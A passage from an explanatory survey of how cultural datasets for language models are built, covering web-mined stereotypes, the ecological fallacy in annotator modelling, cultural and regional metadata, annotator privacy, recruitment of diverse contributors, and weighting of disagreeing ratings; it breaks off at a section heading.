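Some researchers collect statements about cultures from the web instead of choosing informants. Zhou and colleagues argue from five premises that this method can only produce stereotypes.

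1. The resulting datasets consist of statements of the form "in group G, people widely accept belief B". Their makers extract these from web pages and social media, or have a language model write them.
2. A habit can mark someone as a member of a group without anyone remarking on it. An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" is probably from the Midwest.
3. People can also notice the link and talk about it. "Midwesterners say pop" is then a piece of American cultural knowledge in its own right, separate from the habit.
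4. Statements about a group belong to this second kind of knowledge, because somebody had to notice the link before writing it down.
5. The sociolinguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a feature of language that people explicitly discuss.

If so, the datasets would record stereotypes and mainly reflect the outlook of whoever wrote the text, perhaps a traveller posting about culture shock. They would also omit any habit too ordinary for anyone to mention.

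The conclusion is true almost by definition if "stereotype" is used in Labov's sense, but such a stereotype need not be false or insulting. Many Midwesterners do say "pop", and a model that learns this from other people's remarks has learned something true. Zhou and colleagues accept that such datasets can be useful. They write in one place that the method can learn only stereotypes and in another that it captures cultures incidentally. The second, weaker claim has better support, since people often comment on a habit because it exists.

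The argument is most persuasive when a reputation persists after its cause is gone. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that comes from the city's immigrant, industrial past, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A program that collected remarks about Pittsburgh would find the old image repeated many times, but the repetition would not show whether the image was still accurate.

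The conclusion does not apply to every use of text. A researcher who counts how often people in Ohio and Texas write "pop" or "soda" observes the habit itself. The conclusion also does not apply when survey respondents report their own beliefs rather than their compatriots', or when annotators give their own reactions to a comment. Pretraining text contains both habits and remarks about habits, so a model can learn from either.

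Dataset makers could check a mined statement by asking members of the group whether they believe it themselves. *AmchiBias* instead asked annotators whether Goans would recognize a stereotype. That question suits a dataset of stereotypes, but the answers do not establish that the stereotypes are true of toddy tappers or migrants.

### Designing for a known audience

Zhou and colleagues doubt that language technology can soon achieve general cultural competence, and suggest that developers aim for localization instead. Software companies have long localized their products by translating menus and adapting the products to particular markets. For language models, developers would first specify the application and its users, then find out which cultural differences matter in that setting.

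The relevant group then depends on the task. A recipe app might suggest ingredients common where the user lives. For a medical chatbot, patients' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality, and guessing their beliefs from their background could offend them. Developers would also have to state which users they had chosen to serve, a choice that a label like "multilingual" hides.

This is good advice for a hospital or a recipe company. It helps less with a general chatbot, because the developer can't list the users or their requests in advance, and even less with pretraining data, which has to suit every later application. Localization could also reinforce the existing skew if companies adapt their products first for the customers who pay most.

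### From a group to a person

Even when a group is well chosen, its average may be a poor guide to any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy, a problem that the sociologist W. S. Robinson analysed in 1950. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B find a comment offensive. The two majorities disagree, but anyone who guesses people's opinions from their country will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

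Some cultural tests are scored on the false assumption that everyone in a country would give its most common answer. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to find cultural errors in text. In one of their examples, a model playing a Malaysian survey respondent answers "Not well at all". ExCAM marks this as an error because the most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well". The researchers ask for the most typical role, which partly justifies the rule, but the same rule would also mark many real Malaysians' answers as cultural errors.

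Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model predict how individual annotators will label comments. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people in the United States of whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. A second model added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 18 to 24. A third had the same structure, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random. If group membership helped prediction, the second model should have beaten both others. The table gives some of the F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

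| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

Real groups did no better than shuffled ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the baseline had already been trained on each annotator's earlier labels, about 22 per person across the whole sample. The experiment therefore shows that group membership adds little once a model has been trained on someone's past judgements, but it doesn't show whether membership helps when nothing else is known about the person.

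*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) came closer to addressing that question. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the person's ID number.

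For new texts labelled by annotators the model had already seen, adding the four attributes improved the predictions, but adding the identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For annotators the model had never seen, the attributes made almost no difference.

To explain this, the researchers compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. Nearly all the improvement came from the unique group. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would. The model had learned the habits of particular people, which are not a sound basis for predicting how other Hispanic women of that age would annotate.

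Both experiments used only annotators in the United States, so they did not test country or language. A 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues also obtained a different result, finding that demographic information improved predictions while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets and model designs may explain the conflict. The international ratings are consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' results, however, since cultural zone accounted for only a small share of the differences between raters.

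### What group labels are good for

Group labels at least describe the right target when the task is to predict how a whole group's ratings are distributed, rather than one person's rating. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether models can predict that distribution when a prompt names the group. They gave 23 open-weight models texts from three of the same five tasks, with and without a description of the annotator, and compared the models' answers with the group's real ratings.

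Without a description of the annotator, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. In models with post-training, adding a description had little effect on average, but it moved predictions towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Models with only pretraining did not show this asymmetry, so post-training is a possible cause. Developers therefore can't replace missing annotators by asking a model to imitate them.

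A language model asked to answer as a member of a group can miss disagreement within that group. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment about laws governing women's bodies the same average rating, but the men's ratings were near the middle of the scale while the women's ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". When asked to rate the comment as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which did not reflect the views of the women who were offended.

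Group labels on real people's ratings remain useful for finding such differences. Researchers can use them to see which groups are missing from a pool of annotators and which items divide the groups that are present, such as the comments that only raters from traditional, survival-focused countries judged unsafe. They can also check whether a filter makes more mistakes about one group than another. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that group averages can serve as a starting estimate for a person about whom nothing else is known. These averages are probably most informative when the text is about the group itself. For example, gay and transgender annotators tend to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators do.

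These uses require enough people in each group, which limits how finely researchers can divide them. Occhipinti and colleagues used categories for gender, age, race and education that allow 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Their data came from 971 annotators, on average fewer than seven per combination. Each text had about six ratings, so for any one text almost all the combinations had no rating, and the researchers used descriptions with no more than two attributes.

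## Recording culture, language and region as metadata

Anyone who reuses a dataset needs to know what its group labels describe. The tag "Nigerian" could mean that a Nigerian wrote the item, that the item is about Nigeria, or that a Nigerian labelled it. Often these are not all true of the same item. For example, much of the text about Arabs in C4 was written by people who are not Arab. Some analyses also need more than one of these facts. *ModelCitizens* compares insiders' and outsiders' toxicity ratings, which required knowing which community each text was about and whether the annotator belonged to it.

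### Data statements and CrowdWorkSheets

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a description of the people behind it, much as psychologists and medical researchers describe their participants. Surveys of two conferences had found that 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

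The data statement proposed by Bender and Friedman has separate entries for the people who produced the text and the people who annotated it. Both entries include age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. The annotator entry also covers whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. Dataset builders describe the language with a standard code, such as "en-US", and a phrase, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". There is an entry for the topic, but none for the society the text is about.

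McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the current version of data statements in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They want the community concerned to determine the demographic categories, and they ask builders to say whether each value was self-reported or estimated. If people weren't asked, builders should use surveys of a similar population rather than, for example, guess individuals' gender from their names, and they should say when they don't know something. Neither this version nor the earlier one lists country of residence or upbringing among the suggested details about annotators, so a builder could supply every detail on the list and still omit what the cross-country experiments depended on.

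*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) gives dataset builders a set of questions specifically about paid online annotation, from the wording of the task to the maintenance of the finished dataset. The questions include whether builders chose annotators by demographic group, whether the annotators include people from the communities the model will affect, how individual answers became the final labels, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

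Demographic fields can miss experience that affects how annotators judge content. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Annotators with ties to the community judged the images very differently from trained social work graduate students. Recording each annotator's country and language would probably not have distinguished the two groups.

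### What papers report

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers in natural language processing report such details. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a sample coded by hand, the model's answers matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.2%).

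| Detail | Tasks that report it (%) |
|---|---|
| How annotators were recruited | 90.4 |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5 |
| Released guidelines | 34.1 |
| Language proficiency | 24.0 |
| Training | 18.7 |

Too few of the 72 hand-coded tasks gave the annotators' nation of origin for the researchers to measure agreement on it reliably. True reporting rates may be lower still, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump then and slower improvement afterwards.

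Benchmarks are no better documented. Nayeem and Rafiei found that nine of their 16 resources mentioned annotators, but none gave the annotators' attributes in a form that others could inspect. Even when dataset makers record a place, its meaning can be unclear. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, groups nationality, country of origin and internet address under "location". A Moroccan citizen born in France and working in Spain could have a different value for each.

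### Assigning regions to 30.9 billion web pages

Researchers can't survey the people who wrote the pages in a web crawl, so Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to infer a region from each page's web address. They processed all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 so that researchers could compare the text available for a region with the benchmarks that cover that region.

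The researchers first built a lookup table from a sample of Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026. Each record with usable evidence counts as a weighted vote for a region. A national domain ending counts as 2 votes alone, and as 3 if the language settings of both the page and the server support it. A marker such as "/uk/" in a .com address counts as 1.5 votes alone, and as 2 if one of those settings supports it. The researchers added up the votes for each website and for sections of websites, and gave each result a confidence level.

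| Confidence | Minimum votes for the winning region | Minimum share of votes | Minimum number of crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 90% | 3 |
| Medium | 7 | 75% | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 70% | None |

Suppose the sample from a .com site contains 12 pages with a Kenyan marker that the page settings support, and one page with a Ugandan marker that they don't. Kenya gets 24 votes and Uganda 1.5, so Kenya has 94% of the total. The label is high-confidence if the Kenyan pages come from three or more crawls, but low-confidence if they all come from one, because the site may have changed hands or purpose since then.

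A program called the resolver then takes each document's address and uses the first clue it finds:

1. an explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca"
2. a match in the lookup table, trying the most specific part of the site first
3. another country marker in the address
4. a national domain ending.

The resolver ignores domain endings such as .tv (Tuvalu) and .ai (Anguilla), which companies everywhere use. It never reads the document itself. It assigned a region to 25.61% of the documents: 14.97% through the lookup table, 9.49% through the domain ending and the rest through other clues.

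The gaps are largest in English. In an earlier version with only a small sample of FineWeb's English text, 54.6% of documents had a region. The totals for the two versions imply that the resolver found a region for only about 19% of the English documents added later. Yet region labels would be most useful for English, because people write it in so many countries. The largest group in the finished dataset is British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because the .com addresses of American sites often don't indicate a region.

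### How far to trust the regions

To check the labels, Al Ghussin and colleagues drew 1,000 addresses from each confidence level. They compared the resolver's region with the server's location and with the locale each page declares, a code such as "ar_EG" for Arabic in Egypt.

| Confidence of label | Matches declared locale (%) | Matches server location (%) | All three differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
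| High | 41.4 | 21.9 | 14.4 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Low | 9.6 | 17.1 | 22.6 |
| Weak (not from lookup table) | 17.1 | 37.8 | 33.2 |

They interpret the fall from 41.4% to 9.6%, and the rise in the last column, as evidence that the confidence levels identify pages whose region is ambiguous. This is partly right, but the lookup table was built partly from pages' declared language settings, so some of the agreement at the high level results from how the table was made. The weak labels also complicate this interpretation, because they matched both references more often than the medium and low labels did. A developer who kept only labels from the lookup table would therefore discard some of the better-supported ones.

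A mismatch doesn't prove that the resolver is wrong, since the declared locale may be a default that nobody changed. Al Ghussin and colleagues give the example of Egyptian recipes in Arabic on a .com site hosted by a French company. The domain, the server and the page settings would each suggest something different, and there is no agreed answer to check them against.

For this reason, the researchers do not treat a region label as the author's location, the reader's location or membership of a culture. The label shows only that something in the page's address associates it with a country. A Kenyan can publish on a British site, and one company can translate the same text for many countries. In 83 of the 5,954 combinations of language and region that the researchers analysed further, every document came from a single web domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.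 The label is therefore closest to a place of publication, which is separate from the author, the subject and the annotator. Developers who filter a corpus by region, or add the region to training text as a marker, would be grouping text by website rather than by the people who wrote it.

### Labelling topics and comparing them with benchmarks

The regions don't describe what the pages are about, so Al Ghussin and colleagues added topic labels. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each combination of language and region, and used software to group them into topics by the similarity of their embeddings. The software then matched the topics to 14 categories based on Liu and colleagues' division of culture into ideas, language and social life. A language model reviewed almost all the matches and changed 7.1% of them. In American English, for example, "Restaurant Dining" ended up under "concepts"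 and "US Politics" under "demographics".

The topic labels are much less reliable than the region labels. When two people independently categorized 100 topics, their agreement was 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, they settled on a category for 85 topics, and the final automatic labels matched 22.4% of those. The researchers therefore call their topic analyses exploratory.

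They also categorized 277 cultural benchmarks by hand and compared them with the corpus. The corpus had at least 50 documents for each of the 266 combinations of 14 categories and 19 world regions, but 56 combinations (21%) had no benchmark. Benchmarks were missing for 11 of the 14 categories in the Caribbean, 10 in Central America and seven in Central Asia. More than half of the regions had no benchmark on social context, and more than half had none on communicative goals such as persuading.

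The gaps in the benchmarks are fairly good evidence, since they don't depend on the automatic labels. The claim that the corpus covers everything is less informative, because it held even when the researchers randomly reassigned more than three quarters of the topics to other categories. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the result reflects how much text a region has and hardly depends on the text's topic.

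The finer comparison, by language and region together, is more sensitive to how topics are counted. At first, 7.7% of combinations had neither enough documents nor a benchmark, but the software had divided each topic among all 14 categories. When each topic counted towards only one category, the figure rose to 37.6%.

Al Ghussin and colleagues also measured how far the mix of categories differs between regions that share a language, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and 0.071 between Indian and American English, while two random halves of the same region's text were usually less than 0.002 apart. Recording only a language code therefore loses some variation. But about a third of the combinations took more than half of their documents from one web domain, so some of the differences may be between a few websites rather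 than between countries' writing.

### An example record

Dataset makers can ask annotators about their backgrounds, and the answers show why a single metadata field isn't enough. The 104 annotators in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) all lived in Canada or the United States, but they were born in 23 countries, and 49 had migrated to the country where they lived. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) lists native language and region of origin separately. Arabic was the native language of 67 of its 136 annotators, and the regions of origin included the Levant (36), North Africa (18) and the Gulf (7).

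The invented record below describes one person's rating of an English forum comment that mocks an expensive wedding in Lagos.

| Describes | Field | Value | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Language | English, variety unknown | Language identifier | High |
| Text | Region of web address | United Kingdom | Domain ending | Weak |
| Author | Country | Unknown | – | – |
| Subject | Place | Nigeria | Someone who read the text | High |
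| Annotator | Country of residence | Canada | Two-year-old profile on recruitment site | Medium |
| Annotator | Country of upbringing | Nigeria, until age 19 | Annotator's answer | High |
| Annotator | Languages | Yoruba (first), English (fluent) | Annotator's answer | High |
| Annotator | Self-described group | "Yoruba, Muslim" | Annotator's own words | High |
| Label | Offensive? | Yes | Annotator, June 2026 | – |

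The author's country remains unknown because neither the British address nor the Nigerian subject reveals it. The source column matters because different questions about the same thing can get different answers. *Activating the Annotator* recruited some people for their personal experience of a topic, such as immigration or religion, and others for their lack of it. Seven of the 104 later reported experience that the recruitment questions had missed, mostly because those questions were narrower than the later ones.

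Suppose a researcher has ratings of the comment from 200 annotators and wants to know whether people's reactions to it depend on where they grew up or where they live.

| Grew up in | Lives in | Annotators | Found it offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Nigeria | 100 | 70% |
| Nigeria | Canada | 50 | 70% |
| Canada | Canada | 50 | 30% |

With both fields, the researcher can see that moving to Canada made no difference and that people who grew up in the two countries differ by 40 percentage points. If the dataset had a single "culture" field based on residence, it would show 70% for Nigeria and 50% for Canada. The gap would be half as large, and the researcher couldn't tell that the Canadian group contained two sets of people who disagreed. A single field based on upbringing would show the full 40 points here, but it would hide a similar difference for a joke about Canadian politics that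 only residents understand. If annotators filled in the field themselves, some migrants would give their country of upbringing and others their country of residence, and nobody could correct the data afterwards.

### Privacy, law and fixed identities

The same detail can reveal who the annotator is. A pool of a few hundred people in Canada may contain only one Yoruba Muslim who left Nigeria at 19. Anyone who knows she took part could then find all her ratings, including her opinions about religion and politics, even if her name had been removed.

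Annotators on small teams are especially easy to identify from published metadata. For *HateDay* (2024), a hate speech dataset, the researchers recruited three annotators for each language or country and published descriptions of each trio. All three Arabic annotators, for example, were men aged 18 to 29, two with undergraduate degrees and one with a master's, so a colleague could probably work out who they are.

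*GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, also used three annotators per country. It describes each team as a whole so that readers cannot identify individuals. But each team had one man and two women, so if it also published average ratings by gender, the average for Kenyan men would be one man's ratings. Leaving a form blank may not protect an annotator either. Eight of the nine supplied their background voluntarily, and the researchers filled in the ninth's from their own knowledge.

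Recording some categories carries legal or physical risks. European Union law prohibits organizations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a country that punishes homosexuality, an annotator could be imprisoned if a file recording their sexual orientation leaked. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective tasks to report more about annotators, but warn that this should not pressure researchers to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

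A stored label can also make an identity look more fixed than it is. A woman from Goa might call herself Indian in London, Goan in Mumbai and Catholic at home. If a dataset keeps only one of these answers, later users may treat it as a complete description of her. Díaz and colleagues warn of what they call "predatory inclusion", in which builders may recruit a marginalized group to make a dataset more representative without considering how others will use the data, possibly against that group.

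Builders can reduce this last problem by letting annotators describe themselves in their own words, give several answers or decline to answer, and by recording the date. For data that matter to a particular community, McMillan-Major and Bender suggest agreeing on the terms of use with its members. One model is the Kaitiakitanga License, written by the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. McMillan-Major and Bender also recommend a procedure for removing people's data from the original dataset on request, although this doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

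McMillan-Major and Bender advise builders to guard against re-identification by publishing demographics only for the dataset as a whole, and by giving ranges when a group is small. This protects annotators but rules out the analysis of the wedding comment, which requires linking each person's background to their rating. McMillan-Major and Bender also suggest restricted access, so a builder could restrict access to the linked file and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. The smallest group in the wedding example has 50 people, so the builder could publish the example's three rows without releasing anyone's record. The builder could also collect less data. The wedding analysis doesn't use annotators' ethnicity or religion, so there would be no reason to ask about them unless another analysis needed them.

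## Recruiting contributors and combining their judgements

Good metadata can show that a group is missing from a dataset, but someone still has to find members of that group and persuade them to take part.

### Quotas and paid raters

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to widen the range of people whose preferences developers use in post-training. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and had them chat with 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

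Prolific's workers live mostly in Britain, the United States and the rest of Europe. To offset this, the researchers opened separate studies in 33 other countries and set quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places. They also wanted samples that matched the British and American censuses, which required at least 300 people each. That left about 900 places for the other 33 countries, or about 27 each, which is too few to estimate a country's opinion. Participants came from 75 countries of birth, but the sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

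Researchers at Meta chose fewer countries and recruited more people in each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between model answers made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers gave a labelling company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, based where possible on the people in each country who already use generative AI.

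The company missed many of the targets. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment, then selected a subset of 2,215 people who came within ten percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education. One likely reason is that even annotators rating answers in Hindi had to read instructions in English and explain their choices in it so that the company could check them.

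The project also separately surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Participants saw four answers to everyday requests, such as a request for travel tips. Three reflected different values, for example traditional, secular or balanced ones, and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer. Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. This result covers only everyday requests in five countries, but it suggests that recruiting raters from more countries may add less variety than recruiting more kinds of people within each country.

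### What raters get to choose from

Even a varied group of raters can't express a preference for an answer they don't see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that appeals to their faith, but if all four candidate replies are secular, their choice will not reveal this.

When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%. When they asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this second method to produce most of the answers in the Community Alignment dataset.

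They also tested whether a model could learn traditional preferences from PRISM's conversations. A version of Llama 3.3 trained on the original answers beat the untrained model on traditional values 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A version trained on the more varied answers won 82% of the time. GPT-4o stood in for the human raters and also judged the results, so the experiment measures what a model can learn from each set of answers, not how satisfied people would be.

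In the survey, the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This figure is harder to interpret because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant preferred the model's ordinary answer, which may make people look less satisfied with ordinary answers than they were.

### Volunteers and local organizers

Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere, relied on volunteers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. Volunteers wrote requests and answers in their own languages or corrected existing ones, and earned points on a public leaderboard. The dataset has 204,114 items in 65 languages, and about 2% of the items are in English.

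Contributions depended on who joined and kept contributing. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, has 14,597 items, while Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 annotators, but in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one annotator each. A model trained on the Zulu items would learn one person's style and interests. Volunteers also reviewed one another's work, which is difficult in a language with one active contributor. About 68% of those who registered were men, and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35.

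World Wide Dishes collected information about food through people with local ties, whom Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) call community ambassadors in *The Human Labour of Data Work*. By the end of a one-month campaign in April 2024, more than 170 ambassadors and contributors had described 765 dishes from 106 countries.

The ambassadors publicized the project and also helped change it. Community members suggested questions the organizers had not considered, such as when people eat a dish and with what utensils. Ambassadors asked for a website that worked on phones with slow 2G connections, and 62% of contributors used mobile devices. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of Congo could not get online, an ambassador entered their dishes for them. General appeals on social media brought in few contributions, so ambassadors wrote to friends and relatives individually.

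Recruiting through personal networks has limits too. At one point the leaderboard showed that four people had contributed 85 dishes from Algeria and one person had contributed 33 from the Philippines. *The World Wide recipe* (2024), an earlier paper on the dataset, reports that countries with less internet access tended to have more dishes, the reverse of the pattern in a comparable dataset. This probably reflects where the organizers had contacts, since most of them belonged to African machine learning groups. The pattern doesn't show that the contributors themselves lacked internet access.

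### Mixing databases, models and local knowledge

Google built its SCALE repository by combining contributions from local people with cheaper automatic methods. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, collected the names of foods, clothes, festivals, landmarks and other items from 29 countries, in 20 languages. They started with Wikidata, which has gaps for many non-Western countries. They next had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 candidates for each country and topic, in ten rounds of 30. They then asked people in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico, about food, clothing and festivals, which added about 200 items per topic that were not in the Wikidata or Gemini lists.

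Local people checked only the 30% of Gemini's suggestions that were least popular in web searches, because the researchers assumed these were the most likely to be wrong. Up to 210 suggestions in a list of 300 could therefore enter the collection unchecked. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data because databases document them best. The researchers also assigned one main language to each country, which leaves out most of India's languages.

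In a test using SCALE, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mentioned the United States most often when a question named no country, and hardly ever mentioned Indonesia, Ghana or Morocco. Some of the gap may come from SCALE, since a Ghanaian dish, for example, counts only if it is on SCALE's list.

### Who is still missing

| Project | Contributors | Method of recruitment | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Quotas on a crowdwork site | English |
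| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Labelling company with demographic targets | Five, but English also required |
| Aya | 2,997 registered | Volunteers | 65 |
| World Wide Dishes | More than 170 | Ambassadors' networks | Mainly English, with dish names in 131 languages |

All four projects worked through websites, so people without internet access could take part only with someone else's help. This excludes rural people more often than city dwellers. Large samples don't solve the problem, because a survey that matches a country's age structure can still miss everyone who is offline. Community Alignment's targets described existing users of generative AI, so people who are offline would have been left out even if the labelling company had met those targets.

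Aya reached many more languages, but its volunteers had to read and write them comfortably. This requirement excludes languages without a common written form and speakers who never learned to write the language they use at home. An ambassador can write down what these speakers say, but the entry then depends on the ambassador's understanding and translation. Recordings preserve the speaker's own words, though someone usually has to transcribe them before a text model can learn from them.

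### One post and two verdicts

After recruiting a varied group, dataset builders have to decide how to combine its judgements. Suppose 70 people from group A and 30 from group B rate a post, and 21 people in group A (30%) and 24 in group B (80%) find it offensive. That is 45 of the 100 raters, so a majority vote labels the post "not offensive".

The builder could instead give the two groups equal weight. The share is then the average of 30% and 80%, which is 55%, and the label becomes "offensive", although nobody has changed their mind. In general,

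share offended = *w* × 0.30 + (1 − *w*) × 0.80

where *w* is the weight given to group A. The share is exactly 50% when *w* is 0.6, so the post counts as offensive whenever group B has more than 40% of the weight. The table adds two more weightings, for an invented country where 90% of people belong to group A and a forum where 55% of users do.

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share offended | Label |
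|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters as recruited | 70% | 30% | 45% | Not offensive |
| Equal groups | 50% | 50% | 55% | Offensive |
| Country's population | 90% | 10% | 35% | Not offensive |
| Forum's users | 55% | 45% | 52.5% | Offensive |

The builder can't decide which row to use from the ratings alone. Equal weights give each group the same say, so each member of the smaller group has more influence. If the builder weights by population instead, every person counts equally, but a large group can outvote a small one, even on an insult aimed at the small one. If the post mocks group B, the builder might reasonably count only group B's ratings and get 80%. Keeping the raters as recruited is usually the hardest choice to defend, because the weights then depend on who happened to sign up. The builder also has to choose the threshold, and a forum could decide to act when a fifth of its users take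 offence rather than half.

With this many raters, the margin of error on the combined share is about nine percentage points either way, so neither 45% nor 55% is clearly above or below the threshold. The 50-point gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. The builder can therefore report that the groups disagree about this post with more confidence than any single label for it.

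### Population weights

Population weighting is standard in opinion polls, where it corrects for groups that answered too rarely. It works well once the builder has chosen a population, but it makes the results less precise. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, giving the two groups equal weight makes the 100 raters about as informative as 84 equally weighted raters. If only five of the 100 came from group B, the figure would fall to 19, because those five people would determine half the result. If group B had no raters, weighting could not represent it.

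Kirk and colleagues tested who gains and loses when different people choose a model. They drew groups at random from the American participants, picked each group's highest-rated model, and measured how highly other participants had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people rated poorly. Groups of 100 White participants tended to pick models with a higher average rating across the whole American sample than mixed groups of 100 did. A developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-White panel, even though its choices tended to leave people who were not White worse off.

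### Separate labels for each place

A builder can give each group its own label instead of combining their judgements. In the example, the post would be labelled "not offensive" for group A and "offensive" for group B. The five-country hate speech dataset described earlier works this way. This suits a company that runs separate services and can apply different rules in each.

Local labels don't help when both groups use the same forum, since a moderator has to either leave the post up or take it down. They also hide disagreement within each place, including the 30% of group A who were offended. They cost more too, because five raters in each of 29 countries would mean 145 ratings per item. For everyday requests like those in the Meta survey, where people differed much more within countries than between them, the extra labels would add little. They are more useful for items that people in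 different places clearly judge differently, such as insults known in only one country.

### Keeping every label

The builder can also publish disaggregated labels, meaning each annotator's label instead of only the majority label. In the example, the file would contain 100 ratings and the group each rater belongs to. A forum, a researcher and a court could then weight the same ratings differently, and each could see that the groups disagreed.

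PRISM and Community Alignment both publish individual choices. Each PRISM participant wrote their own requests, so usually nobody else rated the same answers. But Community Alignment has 2,582 requests that at least ten people judged, which lets researchers separate disagreement between people from differences between requests.

Publishing disaggregated labels only postpones the choice of weights. A filter still has to remove a post or leave it, and a company that trains a model on all 100 ratings without adjustment has in effect weighted each group by its share of the recruited annotators. Publishing individual labels also carries the privacy risks described earlier. Still, a later user can calculate any of the other results from the full set of labels, which can't be recovered from a majority vote.

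Majority vote can also be the wrong way to verify facts. Stepanyan and colleagues had three local annotators check each selected item and kept it if at least one accepted it, because a genuine regional dish may be unfamiliar elsewhere in the country. Suppose 30% of annotators would recognize such a dish. At least one of three would recognize it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), but a majority would do so only 22% of the time. The rule also lets in more errors. If each annotator has a 10% chance of accepting a nonexistent dish generated by Gemini, the dish passes 27% of the time, compared with 3% under majority vote.

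### Pay and consent

Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Community Alignment paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour for the same work, depending on their country and education. Aya and World Wide Dishes relied on unpaid contributors. Some World Wide Dishes ambassadors hesitated to ask friends to work for nothing, although they also reported that many people joined because they wanted AI systems that worked for people like them.

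Consent requires contributors to understand what they are agreeing to. The University of Oxford had approved the World Wide Dishes consent form, and contributors could translate it, but ambassadors warned that people did not understand it. Hall and colleagues worked with the ambassadors on a shorter version and had to explain terms such as "cookies".

Contributors also need to know what will happen to their work. Aya's licence lets anyone use the data, including companies that sell models. This makes the data more useful to researchers with little money, but the volunteers have no say over later uses and no claim on the profits.

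### Why some communities decline

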